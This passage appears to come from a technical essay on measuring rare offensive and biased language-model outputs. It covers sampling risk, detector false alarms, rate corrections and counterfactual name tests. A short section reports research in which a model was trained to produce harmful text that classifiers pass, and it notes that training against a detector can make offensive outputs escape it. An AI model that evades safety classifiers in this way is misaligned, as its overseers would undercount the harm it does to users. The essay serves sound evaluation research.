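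That alone doesn't prove that the prompts differed in risk. OLMo's overall rate was 0.6%, and if every prompt had carried that risk, about 55% of them would have produced nothing toxic in 100 draws. The evidence that they did differ is that one prompt produced toxic text 19 times in 100. If the risks were equal, even one of 1,000 prompts would be unlikely to produce toxic text six times in 100.

The researchers then hid words in the riskiest prompts to see which ones mattered. An unfinished sentence about a news site and the Confederate flag drew toxic text from Llama in nine of 100 attempts. Hiding any one of five words, including "Under" and "high", reduced the count to between zero and two. The search picks out only words that lower the count, so luck may explain part of the fall, and the difference between nine and two is little more than two standard errors. Still, new prompts written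 around words found this way drew toxic text from OLMo 3.0% of the time, five times its overall rate. Some of the risk evidently carries over to other prompts that contain the same words, which could help a developer repair more than one prompt at a time.

Stereotypes can be harder to classify as rare outputs. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) asked models for batches of 24 stories about people in various occupations and tallied the main characters by gender and ethnicity. As the number of stories grew, the shares stayed centred on the same values, within 4%. This kind of skew is a stable property of the prompt, so drawing more stories only measures it more precisely.

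A model's stories can be biased as a group even when no single story is objectionable. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) tests for this by comparing responses to requests for children's stories that differ only in whether the child is a son or a daughter. It covers every combination of 16 models, 12 narrators and 35 countries, with five stories for each version of the request, or 67,200 in all. A tester who repeated only one version, even a million times, would not expose the bias.

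Some studies divide the variation in models' answers among prompts, models and chance. In *SHARP* (2026), which scores several kinds of social harm, the choice of prompt explained 25.8% of the variance and the choice of model 13.9%. But a second analysis in the same paper, which treated the prompts' effects as random, put their variance near zero, so the 25.8% figure is weak evidence. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in output quality to prompts and 11% to repeated draws, but only 4% of the variance in output quantity to prompts and 34% to repeated draws. The balance therefore depends on what the researcher measures. Variance also mostly describes typical answers, and rare answers may behave differently.

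### Temperature and random seeds

The split between prompts and draws also depends on the sampling temperature. Near zero, almost all the risk lies in the prompts, and raising the temperature shifts more of it to the draws.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested whether models respond differently to the same harmful request on different draws. He used 876 requests and four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, and generated answers at four temperatures with five random seeds (the numbers that start a computer's sequence of random choices). A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Averaged over the models, the label changed between seeds for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0.

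The rate of full compliance was lowest at the higher temperature of 1.0, at 3.0%, perhaps because the answers were less coherent. A lower temperature makes a model's behaviour more predictable, which helps someone investigating a complaint, but it doesn't necessarily make the model safer.

Greedy decoding is less repeatable in practice than in theory. Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text with all five seeds for only 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for 17.6%. Larsen suggests that small rounding differences in the processors are the likely cause. A developer can therefore fail to reproduce an offensive answer even at temperature 0. Some of the label changes came from the judge, which gave different labels to identical answers.

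Five draws reveal only fairly common failures. If a request has a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, five draws will include one about 0.5% of the time, so the changes Larsen counted mostly reflect much larger risks. The changes were also concentrated in requests where the rules are unclear. Labels were unstable for 89% of requests for copyrighted text and for none of those about self-harm. Labels might likewise be less stable for a request for a joke about a nationality than for a request for a slur, but Larsen did not test offensive language separately.

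### Changing conversations in OpenAI's replays

In OpenAI's deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues used real traffic to separate two sources of error in their forecasts for GPT-5.4. They isolated the effect of the simulated environment by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations and comparing the results with its real answers. They then isolated the effect of changed prompts by comparing that replay with one based on GPT-5.2's conversations, keeping the model and environment the same. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

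The paper's appendix appears to allow the same split for hate and harassment in the two earlier releases. The table gives rates per 100,000 answers, assuming that the paper's baseline simulations replay each model on its own conversations.

| Model and category | Replay of the previous model's conversations | Replay of its own conversations | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, hate | 20.2 | 37.9 | 38.0 |
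| GPT-5.2, hate | 27.6 | 14.3 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.1, harassment | 38.6 | 34.2 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.2, harassment | 29.2 | 37.6 | 56.0 |

If every conversation carried the same risk, swapping one set of conversations for another would not change the rate of offensive answers, except by chance. For hate, the swap changed the rate by a factor of about 1.9 in both releases, which is about three standard errors if each replay used 200,000 conversations. Hateful answers therefore depended on which conversations the model received, although these figures don't show whether a few conversations or many carried the extra risk. For harassment, the changes were small enough to be chance, and the environment explains most of the error.

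GPT-5.1 produced more hateful output in deployment than GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, and both models in the table produced more when they continued GPT-5.1's conversations. Users may have asked for different things in those conversations, but the conversations also contained GPT-5.1's answers, and earlier hateful answers may have encouraged later ones.

The drift in rates while a single model was in service is only weak evidence for rare prompts. Unlucky draws can't produce a lasting drift if the model, its instructions and its users stay the same, because their probability is then fixed. But OpenAI updated the instructions during these periods, and small samples fluctuate anyway. If the weekly rates for GPT-5 came from the study's 200,000 conversations, spread over almost 14 weeks, each week would contain fewer than two hateful answers on average, so much of the apparent drift in the rarest categories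 could be noise.

### Long conversations and other languages

In a long conversation, an unlucky draw can create a dangerous prompt, because the model's answer becomes part of the text it receives next. Suppose each of a chatbot's answers usually has a one-in-a-million risk of containing an insult, but after one insult the risk rises to 10% for each later answer. A user who has been insulted once has a 41% chance of another insult within the next five answers. Overall prevalence would rise by only about half, even if every insulted user stayed for those five answers.

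This may be what happened with Tencent's Yuanbao. To reproduce such a case, a tester must cut the conversation just before the first insult, because any later starting point already includes the unlikely draw.

A translated prompt is a new prompt and may carry a different risk. The difference is hard to measure because the detector's scores may also depend on the language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) examined reward models, which score other models' answers. On safety questions, language explained 1% to 8% of the variance in some models' scores beyond what the predictability of the text explained. If a chatbot appears more offensive in Hindi than in English, a tester should have speakers of both languages check a sample before attributing the difference to the chatbot.

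### Rerunning a single complaint

A developer can often tell whether an offensive answer came from a rare prompt or a rare draw by running the prompt many times, doing the same with paraphrases of it, and comparing the two rates of offensive answers. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses a similar design to study cultural values, comparing the spread of answers to the same question across ten random seeds with the spread across 30 wordings at temperature 0. Tests for rare offensive outputs should run the paraphrases at the product's usual temperature, since temperature 0 could hide the failure.

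The rerun has to use the same version of the model and restore everything it received, including the operator's hidden instructions and the conversation so far. Extra draws can't correct a mistake in this setup. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that averaging over more questions, wordings and repetitions reduces random error but doesn't remove the effects of a particular temperature or model. The original offensive answer shouldn't count towards the rate, because it is the reason the developer chose the prompt.

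| Original prompt | Paraphrases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Often offensive | Often offensive | A dangerous region of use, which the developer can repair |
| Often offensive | Rarely offensive | A fault tied to one wording or conversation |
| Rarely offensive | Often offensive | A dangerous region in which the user happened to choose a safer wording |
| Rarely offensive | Rarely offensive | An unlucky draw, with no particular prompt to repair |

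Ten reruns are enough to recognise a very dangerous prompt. If the risk of an offensive answer is 50%, the chance of ten clean answers is about one in 1,000. Ruling out smaller risks takes more reruns. After 300 clean reruns, the 95% upper limit on the risk, by the rule of three, is still 1%, which is 10,000 times as high as one in a million. After 3,000, it is one in 1,000. At 300 tokens per answer, 3,000 reruns use less than a million tokens, a trivial amount for a company that runs a chatbot.

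Testing many paraphrases matters more than repeating each one many times. If one wording in 25 is dangerous, 100 paraphrases have a 98% chance of including at least one, while five have only an 18% chance. Each paraphrase still needs several answers. *Brittlebench* (2026) points out that when tests of models' sensitivity to wording use only one answer per paraphrase, the measured effect of wording includes the effect of chance and is therefore only an upper limit. Thirty answers to each of 100 paraphrases would again total 3,000.

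For a suspected stereotype, the developer also has to keep the wording and change the group, as in the comparisons of Google's AI Overviews.

The developer could also estimate the repeat rate for the whole service by running the test on every offensive output found in a sample of traffic. GPT-5.4's sample of about 700,000 conversations contained roughly 270 answers that the detector labelled hateful. Rerunning each prompt 20 times would take about 5,400 answers, less than 1% of the original sample size. The developer would first have to exclude prompts that asked for abuse, because they would produce it again on almost every draw.

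## Whether detectors can recognise one offensive output in a million

Rerunning a prompt is informative only if a detector labels the new answers correctly, and every other method described so far also depends on a detector. When failures are this rare, labelling errors can make a measurement useless even if the developer has plenty of outputs.

Suppose a developer collects 30 million outputs, of which 30 are offensive, and runs a detector that catches 90% of offensive outputs (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones (its false positive rate). The detector will flag about 27 offensive outputs and about 30,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 will be correct. A developer who counted every flag as an offensive output would report a prevalence of about 1,001 per million, a thousand times the true figure.

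The false alarms also hide changes in the prevalence of offensive outputs. If the prevalence doubled, the detector would flag 27 more outputs, but chance typically moves the number of false alarms by about 170 from its average. Even with 3 billion outputs, the doubling would add only 2,700 flags, and chance would move the number of false alarms in each sample by about 1,700.

The table gives the results for lower false positive rates, with the same 30 million outputs and the same sensitivity.

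| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300 | 8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 30 | 47% |

For even half of its flags to be correct, a detector needs a false positive rate about as low as the prevalence of offensive outputs. Most classifiers give each output a score. The developer can reduce false alarms by flagging only outputs with very high scores, but the detector will then miss more of the offensive ones.

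### Reviewing the flagged outputs

The usual remedy is two-stage labelling, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens every output, and people or a stronger model review what it flags. In the example, the first stage reduces 30 million outputs to about 30,000. At 30 seconds each, a person could review these in 250 hours, compared with 250,000 hours for the whole sample.

The reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, 300 harmless outputs remain in the count, 11 times the number of real cases. Having three people read each output and taking the majority would leave only about nine if their mistakes were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a joke ambiguous enough to mislead a classifier may well mislead two people out of three. A stronger model costs less than three people but may make the same mistakes as the first classifier, especially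 if both were trained on similar labels.

Meta's data on BlenderBot 3 resemble a two-stage test in which users flagged messages and paid crowdworkers reviewed the flags. The review made the count more accurate, but it couldn't find the great majority of inappropriate messages, because users had never flagged them.

### Correcting the measured rate

A developer who knows how often the detector errs can also correct the rate by calculation. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), whose derivation starts from the two sources of flags, gives a relation equivalent to this one:

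measured rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for the prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it in this form:

prevalence = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the example, the measured rate is 0.10009%. Subtracting the false positive rate of 0.1% and dividing by 0.899 gives the true prevalence, one in a million. But this works only because the example supplies the exact error rates. If the developer believed that the false positive rate was 0.09%, the corrected prevalence would be about 112 per million, and at 0.11% it would be negative.

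An error in the sensitivity matters much less. Using 80% instead of 90% would change the estimate only from 1.0 to 1.1 per million. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide human labelling between measuring sensitivity and measuring false alarms. For rare offensive outputs, nearly all the labelling would have to go into false alarms, and it still wouldn't be enough, because bringing the final error from this source down to 20% would require labelling about 31 billion harmless outputs.

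The measurement would fail even if the false positive rate were known exactly. The number of false alarms in 30 million outputs would still vary by about 170 through chance alone. That produces an error of about six per million in the corrected prevalence, six times the prevalence being measured.

Published uses of the correction concern much more common events. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a classifier that finds similar pairs of items in reviews of scientific papers. The classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged three of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false positive rate of 3.2%. The researchers set the corrected rate to zero when the measured rate falls below 3.2%. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a developer who did the same with offensive language would report zero for almost any rare failure.

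*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when a judge is barely better than guessing. In the worked example the judge is fairly good, but the correction still fails because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The paper also describes an alternative that adjusts the average of the human labels using the judge's labels on a larger sample. But at a prevalence of one in a million, a sample of 3,000 human-labelled outputs would contain no offensive ones 99.7% of the time.

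### Outputs that nobody has reviewed

Neither two-stage labelling nor the correction shows how many offensive outputs the detector missed. To estimate this number, a developer could have people read a random sample of unflagged outputs. If they read 3,000 and find nothing offensive, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the share of unflagged outputs that are offensive. That is a thousand times the rate the developer is trying to measure. Among 30 million outputs, this bound would allow for up to 30,000 missed cases in addition to the 27 the detector found.

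Showing that the detector misses no more than one offensive output per million outputs would take about 25,000 hours of reading at 30 seconds each. Reading mainly those that scored just below the detector's threshold helps if the missed cases are there. If 300,000 outputs fall in this band, and reviewers read 3,000 of them and find nothing offensive, the band probably contains no more than about 300 missed cases. The other 29.7 million outputs could still contain missed cases, such as a polite stereotype with one of the lowest scores.

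Developers can instead measure sensitivity by running the detector on outputs they already know to be offensive. But when only one output in a million is offensive, few examples occur naturally, so most would have to come from adversarial prompts. The 90% sensitivity in the example might then be for provoked insults, which may be easier to recognise than the ones ordinary users receive.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied customer-service agents that handle transactions over several turns and found that a model judge recognised only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. On one data set the judge reported no defects, so its rate could not be usefully corrected for the ones it missed. If such a judge reported a defect rate of 10%, the true rate could be 29% to 56%. The paper calls this range an illustration because it did not measure false alarms and measured sensitivity for patterns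 instead of single turns. These limitations do not affect its conclusion that a near-zero rate from an insensitive judge is uninformative.

### Where classifiers and judges make mistakes

Real detectors flag some kinds of harmless output more often than others, though the calculations above treat them all as equally likely to cause a false alarm. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five widely used commercial moderation services and found that they relied heavily on words that name groups. They tended to miss hate speech that used coded language instead of such words, especially when it concerned LGBTQIA+ people or people with disabilities. They also tended to flag harmless descriptions containing words such as "Jews" or "Muslims", text written in dialect, replies to hate speech, and reclaimed slurs.

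Suppose 1% of outputs mention a group such as Muslims, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of those but only 0.01% of the others. In a sample of 30 million, each set would produce about 3,000 false alarms, so half the false alarms would come from the 1% of outputs that mention the group. A developer who trained a model to reduce the number of flags might teach it to avoid mentioning Muslims, which wouldn't make its other answers less offensive.

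Detectors can also miss implicit insults. Surana and colleagues review research in which GPT-4o often misread hateful metaphors, and in which ShieldGemma and Llama Guard, two models built to detect unsafe text, often classified them as harmless. They also describe an experiment that used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write harmful text that classifiers would pass. The model learned to produce many forms of such text.

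Something similar may happen by accident when a developer trains a model against its own detector. Suppose that 90% of a model's offensive outputs are insults and 10% are stereotypes. The detector catches 99% of the insults and 9% of the stereotypes, so its overall sensitivity is 90%. If training removes 95% of the insults and none of the stereotypes, sensitivity falls to about 37%, because stereotypes now make up most of the remaining offensive outputs. Correct flags would fall by 94%, but the number of offensive outputs would fall by about 86%. A developer who still assumed 90% sensitivity would underestimate how often the new model produces offensive outputs.

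Language can also affect a detector's scores, as *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* found for some reward models. If a detector caught 90% of insults in English and 45% in Hindi, a chatbot that was equally abusive in both would appear half as abusive in Hindi. A developer would have to measure the detector's sensitivity separately in each language, leaving even fewer known offensive outputs for each measurement.

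Human labels don't settle every case, because people disagree. If one person in five finds an output offensive, a majority vote of three randomly chosen people has about a 10% chance of labelling it offensive. If one output in 1,000 is like this, a sample of 30 million will contain about 3,100 borderline outputs labelled offensive, a hundred times the number of clear cases in the example. A rate of one in a million is therefore meaningful only with a strict definition and raters who apply it in much the same way. The same difficulty arises with model judges, as in Larsen's study of random seeds.

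Detectors also change over time. If a new version's false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 0.101%, it would produce 300 extra false alarms in 30 million outputs, ten times the number of offensive ones. Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's scores on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts because OpenAI had changed its graders (models that label other models' answers) since first publishing the scores.

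A scoring service can also shut down. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that the service will run until 31 December 2026 and that its operators will not help users move to a replacement. Gehman and colleagues used it to score RealToxicityPrompts, and EvoTox and the recent GPT-2 replication also relied on it. After it closes, researchers will not be able to score a new model's answers with it. They can still compare new models with old ones by rescoring both sets of answers with another detector, but only if someone has kept the old answers.

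### The case for model graders

OpenAI's replay study suggests that a false positive rate of 0.1% is too pessimistic for a modern reasoning model used as a grader. False alarms count as flags, so a grader's false positive rate can't be much higher than the share of answers it flags. The hate grader flagged 11.4 of every 100,000 GPT-5 answers after release. Even if all of those flags were wrong, its false positive rate would be about one in 9,000. The extremism grader flagged fewer than one in 100,000 GPT-5.2 answers, which suggests a false positive rate of at most a few in 100,000, allowing for the small number of cases.

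The judge that Angell and colleagues used also seems to have produced few false alarms. Olmo-3-7B answered each request 10,000 times, and the judge labelled at least one answer as harmful for 17.9% of requests. Even if all those labels were false alarms, and false alarms were equally likely on every request, the judge's false positive rate would be only about one in 50,000. Most of the answers were presumably refusals, though, which are easy to recognise as safe.

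In a sample of 30 million outputs, a grader with a false positive rate of one in 100,000 would flag about 300 harmless outputs and 27 offensive ones. A person could review them all in an afternoon. A good grader therefore makes it practical to find examples of one-in-a-million failures, although the developer still doesn't know how many the grader missed.

Another argument for graders is that a steady error matters less when a developer compares two models. Williams and colleagues applied the same graders to simulated and real answers, so a constant false positive rate would not reverse the direction of a change, but it could badly distort the size. The measured rate of hate rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, a factor of 3.3. If ten flags per 100,000 had been false alarms for each model, the true rate would have risen twentyfold.

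Williams and colleagues write that OpenAI had previously validated the graders for its system cards, but that the graders may still be imperfect. They do not publish the graders' sensitivity or false positive rates. The close match between forecasts and real rates is good evidence about the simulation, but it can't replace these figures. It is only weak evidence about the grader, because a grader that wrongly flagged every mention of a nationality would do so both before and after release.

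Angell and colleagues define the risk of a prompt as the probability that a judge classifies an answer as harmful. Their judge scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. An answer that scores 0.5 therefore counts as safe, and a different cut-off would give different risks. If a prompt has an estimated risk of 5 in a trillion and the judge wrongly flags just one refusal in a billion, direct sampling would produce 200 times as many false alarms as harmful answers.

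### Stereotypes that appear only in comparison

Even a perfectly accurate detector that reads one output at a time would miss stereotypes like those in Google's AI Overviews, because they appear only when outputs are compared. Similarly, a chatbot's suggestion to study nursing becomes a stereotype if Amanda and John ask the same question and it suggests nursing to her and medicine to him. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) therefore uses counterfactual questions, which are versions of one question that differ only in an attribute such as sex.

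OpenAI used this approach to test whether a user's name changes ChatGPT's answers, in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025). Earlier research had mostly concerned decisions that institutions make about people, such as whom to interview for a job. OpenAI first released the work in October 2024, with a summary titled *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*.

ChatGPT often knows a user's name because its memory has stored it or the user has asked for help with an email. The researchers kept the request the same, changed the name and generated an answer for each version. GPT-4o then rated whether the difference between the two answers reflected a harmful stereotype. In the published example, the answers were for users named John and Amanda, but GPT-4o wasn't told this.

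The researchers also used GPT-4o to study private conversations without reading them. It analysed millions of real requests and reported only the trends. People checked its ratings on public chats. The study covered six models, 66 tasks in nine domains, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups.

OpenAI reports that names made no difference to the overall quality of the answers. GPT-4o found harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of all cases, and in up to about 1% in some domains with older models. Open-ended tasks with long answers had the highest rates, and "Write a story" was the worst prompt tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most biased model, while the newer ones stayed below 1% on every task. Fewer than 1% of the differences caused by names reflected a harmful stereotype. This percentage excludes cases in which the name made no difference, which the 0.1% figure includes.

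Some differences were hard to classify. Users with female-sounding names more often received stories with female protagonists, which some of them might welcome. OpenAI says that users are unlikely to notice such differences.

GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes agreed with people's ratings more than 90% of the time. This agreement means little without the share of stereotypes among the pairs of responses that people checked, which OpenAI's summary does not give. If only 0.1% of those pairs contained a stereotype, a rater that never reported one would be right 99.9% of the time. Agreement was lower on racial and ethnic stereotypes, and GPT-4o also found fewer of them. The model being tested may have treated racial groups more evenly, or GPT-4o may have missed more of the differences.

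Hiding the names from the rater helps explain how researchers could measure a rate of 0.1% with an imperfect rater. If the rater's mistakes are random, it will wrongly see a stereotype in a pair of answers about as often as it would if the answers were swapped. Researchers can subtract the number of pairs that fit the reverse of a stereotype from the number that fit the stereotype, which cancels the false alarms on average, but the false alarms still add noise. If the rater made such mistakes in 5% of pairs in each direction, measuring an excess of 0.1% to within 20% would take about 2.5 million pairs, and measuring an excess of one in a million equally precisely would take about 2.5 trillion.

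### Later tests with names and groups

Later studies disagree about how much names matter, partly because they give models different tasks. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) had six locally run models complete sentences by choosing between two first names. Across 300,000 answers, the models more often chose names that were white, older, more popular and less stereotypically male. Gender had the largest effect and race the smallest, and the choices depended heavily on the sentence.

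These preferences are compatible with OpenAI's low rates. Forcing a model to choose a name reveals even a slight preference, but a user's name is irrelevant to most of a chatbot's answers. OpenAI's test measured how often such preferences affected answers to ordinary requests, as judged by GPT-4o.

Another advantage of forced choices is that a simple program can count them. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a counterbalanced test of this kind, without a model judge, and finds clear differences that only bias towards or against certain groups could explain. But such tests leave out tone and emphasis. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) argues that multiple-choice answers and token probabilities therefore cannot fully measure this kind of fairness, and evaluates open-ended responses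 as well.

In OpenAI's study, Eloundou and colleagues reported that post-training reduced harmful stereotypes. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, by contrast, finds that reinforcement learning that rewards only helpfulness makes models' responses differ more between groups on two fairness tests. Both results could be right, since OpenAI's post-training rewards more than helpfulness. Together they suggest that the effect of post-training depends on what a developer rewards, so a low rate for one model is a poor guide to the next.

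Measured bias can also depend on how a prompt signals identity. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that state a person's group with prompts that imply it through a name or a puzzle. It measures net bias, the percentage of answers that shift in a person's favour minus the percentage that shift against them. For most models, net bias was lower with names than with direct statements, so a test based on names could miss how a model treats users who state their religion or nationality. Net bias can also hide unequal treatment, because a model that favours a group in 10% of cases and disfavours it in another 10% scores zero.

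Random variation in a model's answers is a more basic problem for these comparisons. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness in generative models, asked a model which of two people, Philippe and Elena, was a top manager and which an assistant, given a fact about each one's hobbies. Swapping the names changed the answer, but so did running the same prompt again, so the change after the swap may not reflect bias. On the rerun, the model justified its new answer with the opposite claim about the same hobby.

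Testers can separate bias from chance by measuring how often the answer changes when the prompt stays the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) made this comparison for decisions about whether a patient should receive a strong opioid. The table gives the share of decisions that changed.

| Model | Same patient, repeated run | Different name, same random seed |
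|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 8.3% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Ministral 3 | 16.0% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 11.0% | 2.9% |

Changing the name never altered the decision more often than repeating the run did. Gemma 3's pain severity ratings varied with the name slightly more than chance would suggest, but most of that effect came from one of the two white male names used for comparison. The other patients' ratings were on average 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. When a test uses only one name per group, researchers can easily mistake the effect of that particular name for a bias about the group.

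The models may still have been unfair even though the test found no clear effect. Depending on the model, it could not reliably detect differences smaller than 4 to 14 percentage points in the share of patients offered a strong opioid. Detecting a difference as small as the 0.1% stereotype rate that OpenAI reported would require far larger samples. If a chatbot insulted users with one kind of name once in a million answers and users with another kind twice in a million, a tester would need about 25 million answers for each group to detect the difference. The expected counts would then be 25 and 50, which differ by nearly three standard errors, if the detector found every insult and raised no false alarms.
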